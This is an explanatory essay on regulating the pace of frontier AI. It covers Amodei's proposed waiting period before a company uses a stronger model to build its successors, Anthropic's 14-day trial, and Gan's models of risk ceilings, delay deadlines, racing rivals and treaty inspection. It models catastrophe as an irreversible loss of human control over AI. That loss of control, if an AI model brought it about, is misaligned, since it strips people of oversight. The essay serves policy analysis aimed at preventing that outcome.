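Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risk could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, and pacing of the frontier.

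*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes a proposed speed limit under which a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

A rich company cannot buy its way out of a waiting period, as it can with a price ceiling. But a waiting period does little to reduce compute, because the company can keep running its chips to serve customers or continue its research with the previous model. This is why the projected delays are fairly short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model, and Lifland reports the group's own projections.

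| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. For the longer wait, they also depend on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wording covers only "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

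Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that pressure from investors and competitors kept the wait below the recommended 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, might be enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

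A company could also let the 60 days pass without doing any safety work. The wait would improve safety more if evaluators had access to the new model throughout and could extend the period when they found a problem.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline together

How much a delay improves safety depends on how productive safety research is, and nobody has measured that. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a single AI lab in which this productivity is the central unknown, and asks whether a regulator can promise limits on both monthly danger and delay.

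The lab divides its compute among customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. At full speed, the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and its hazard, the rate at which it threatens to happen each month, is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

- $F$ is the capability of the lab's best model. It runs from 0, when AI fully automates coding, to 1, when AI dominates top experts.
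- $\dot F$ is the speed at which capability rises.
- $h(F)$ is the danger of operating a model at that level for a month.
- $k(F)$ is the danger of advancing, per unit of capability gained.
- $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard.

A lab that slows down still advances through the same capability levels, so the total danger from advancing stays the same, but it operates each model for months longer. Delay therefore reduces risk only if the lab learns enough about safety in the extra time, or if it later passes through the most dangerous levels faster.

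The risk ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The deadline is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The lab has to halve that 5.8 times. With all its compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the productivity that Gan assumes, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30, the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff plus the 12 months of permitted delay. Before rounding, the arithmetic is

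$$\frac{5.84 \times 2.94}{18 + 12} \approx \frac{17.2}{30} \approx 0.57$$

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can satisfy both promises. This minimum is optimistic because it assumes a lab puts all its compute into safety research for 30 months, and such a lab would never build the final model.

Gan then describes a plan that works at a productivity of 0.69. For the first 12 months, the lab stops improving its models and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so the lab now has four times as much, and a path that would have taken 50% of its compute takes only 12.5%. The other 87.5% goes to safety research. The lab gains 2.8 halvings in the first year and another 4.0 during development. It needs one more halving than the minimum calculation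 allows, because advancing to the final model at full speed is as dangerous as operating it.

| Productivity relative to Gan's assumption | Can the regulator promise both? |
|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown |
| 0.69 | Yes, at a cost of 13% of five-year services |
| 1 | Yes, at a cost of 4.1% of five-year services |

If the productivity of safety research is 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe. The 75% risk at full speed is not directly comparable, because it assumes Gan's starting value for productivity. At that value, the plan would leave a 2% risk.

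The 13% is a loss in the value that customers receive over five years, but they receive nothing for the first 30 months, which few companies that depend on revenue could survive. The plan with the smaller loss, for a regulator confident that productivity is at least 1, stops development for 7.5 months and then gives customers 38.9% of compute. It leaves an 8% risk, and customers still lose about half the value of the first two years. Gan does not count survival as a benefit to customers, so the loss figures measure only what customers give up for safety.

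### Which inputs are judgments

Gan says that the scenario's numbers show what AI Futures Project's example implies and are not estimates.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Risk with a risk ceiling | 40% | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Time a rival needs to catch up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
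| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's assumption |
| Danger from operating models and from advancing | Half each | Gan's assumption |
| Danger in the second half of the capability range | Three-quarters | Gan's assumption |
| Later hazard removed by a month of ordinary safety research | 8.3% | Fitted to the fall in risk from 75% to 40% |
| Risk ceiling | 0.0492 a month | Set so that it uses exactly 12 months of delay |

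Every result depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan derives from a guess that a risk ceiling would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan converts this to a monthly rate by treating the ceiling as a 12-month pause. A regulator who expects half that reduction is already below 0.57.

Gan repeats the calculation, replacing the 75% full-speed risk with 25%, 10% and 5%, which are closer to other forecasts, and gets the same productivity limits. The limits stay the same because the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the risk. If a regulator kept the original ceiling, a lower risk would make it easier to meet.

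The plan is most vulnerable if safety methods developed on weaker models stop working on stronger ones. If half the knowledge is lost by the end of takeoff, the plan needs higher productivity than Gan starts with. A regulator therefore needs evidence on both how quickly researchers find safety methods and how well those methods carry over to stronger models.

### Deciding which promise gives way

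A regulator that limits both compute and the permit price may be unable to hold both limits when demand is high. Selling unlimited permits at the ceiling price allows compute to exceed its limit, while if the regulator sells only from a limited reserve, the price can rise above the ceiling once the reserve runs out. Gan draws the parallel with Weitzman's analysis of prices and quantities.

If the risk ceiling takes priority, less productive safety research leads to longer delays. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down just enough to stay within the ceiling finishes up to 12 months late if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months late if it is half as productive and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive.

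If the deadline takes priority, less productive safety research makes the final model more dangerous. Under Gan's formula, the hazard from operating that model is at least 0.08 a month when safety research is half as productive as assumed, even if the lab could somehow devote all its compute to safety for 30 months. When it is a quarter as productive, the hazard is at least 0.48 a month, or a 38% chance of catastrophe in a single month.

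A rule that lets a developer exceed the risk ceiling after a year's delay is a safety valve that requires waiting instead of paying. Developers would use it when safety research has turned out to be weak, which is also when going ahead is most dangerous. The price ceiling has a similar flaw if demand for compute jumps because AI has become more dangerous. The law should specify in advance whether the risk ceiling or the limit on delay will be relaxed, and by how much. Otherwise the developer will ask for an exemption after it has already waited a year, when it has the most to gain. One compromise, similar to a limited reserve, would allow at most a fixed amount of extra risk after the deadline.

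A monthly limit alone can still allow a high total risk. A lab that stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe. Gan's plan is much less risky only because its hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk over the period would prevent a developer from repeatedly using the full monthly allowance.

Rules on compute shares, and rules that make labs use older models for research, fix the dates and let the risk vary. Gan finds that if safety research achieved nothing, minimum compute shares would raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points. This is because the lab would operate dangerous models for more months and learn nothing from the delay. Gan's lag is 21 months, much longer than Amodei's wait, so the size of the effect does not apply to Amodei's proposal.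 But the result shows that a wait reduces risk only under certain conditions, mainly that the safety work is useful.

### When a rival keeps racing

Developers often argue that they need room above a limit because a rival will not stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the model and finds that limiting only one country can raise the risk for everyone. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race. A risk ceiling in the leading country lowers the danger from its own lab but raises the global chance above 80%. Requiring the leader to use older models for research has the same effect.

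Both rules slow the leader mainly towards the end of takeoff. The rival can then catch up when AI is already highly capable, so two countries are operating very dangerous AI instead of one. An early pause works much better. If the leader alone stops for 12 months and continues its safety research, the global risk falls from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% if both countries stop.

These results depend on four assumptions about the rival:

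- It starts six months behind and never slows down.
- It learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed.
- It gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's methods, and closes 10.6% of the gap in capability each month this way.
- Danger ends in both countries as soon as either one finishes its takeoff.

The 81% comes from AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it directly. The results also depend heavily on when the danger is assumed to end. After a 24-month pause by both countries, the risk is 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger for both, but 79% if each country remains dangerous until its own takeoff is over. A regulator should not treat these percentages as forecasts. The more useful finding is that a limit on the leader can backfire if it slows the leader late and leaves the rival unrestricted.

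If a safety valve is justified by foreign competition, the regulator should release extra compute only on evidence that a foreign rival is catching up. A developer's willingness to pay is not enough, because it may pay for extra compute that is profitable even when every foreign rival is far behind. Competition between companies under the same limit doesn't justify a release either, since the limit restricts all of them, and selling an exemption to one would give the others a reason to demand their own.

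The extra room could also be small. In Gan's model, a leader that keeps just 0.86% of its compute on capability research never loses the lead, because a rival that relies on copying slows down as it gets closer. If the leader keeps only 0.5% on capability research, with a quarter of its compute on safety, the rival can overtake it after about 20 months. The 5% left over under AI Futures Project's minimum shares would therefore be more than enough to stay ahead, although the lead would still shrink. A stronger rival would catch up sooner. One with as much compute as the leader, starting six months behind, would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12. Better security would also help the leader by slowing the copying that gives the rival most of its speed.

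If both countries agree to stop, the time each has to react to cheating shrinks as compute grows. The rival would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at first but too slow after a year.

Gan calculates that both countries would find such an agreement worth its monitoring costs for 18.9 months in the main example, 25.5 months if both also commit to verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. These figures are only illustrative, because no evidence supports the values Gan assigns to winning and to survival. But a treaty that lets a country exceed its limit when a rival cheats would need inspections that get faster every year, or a limit that tightens as the stock of chips grows.
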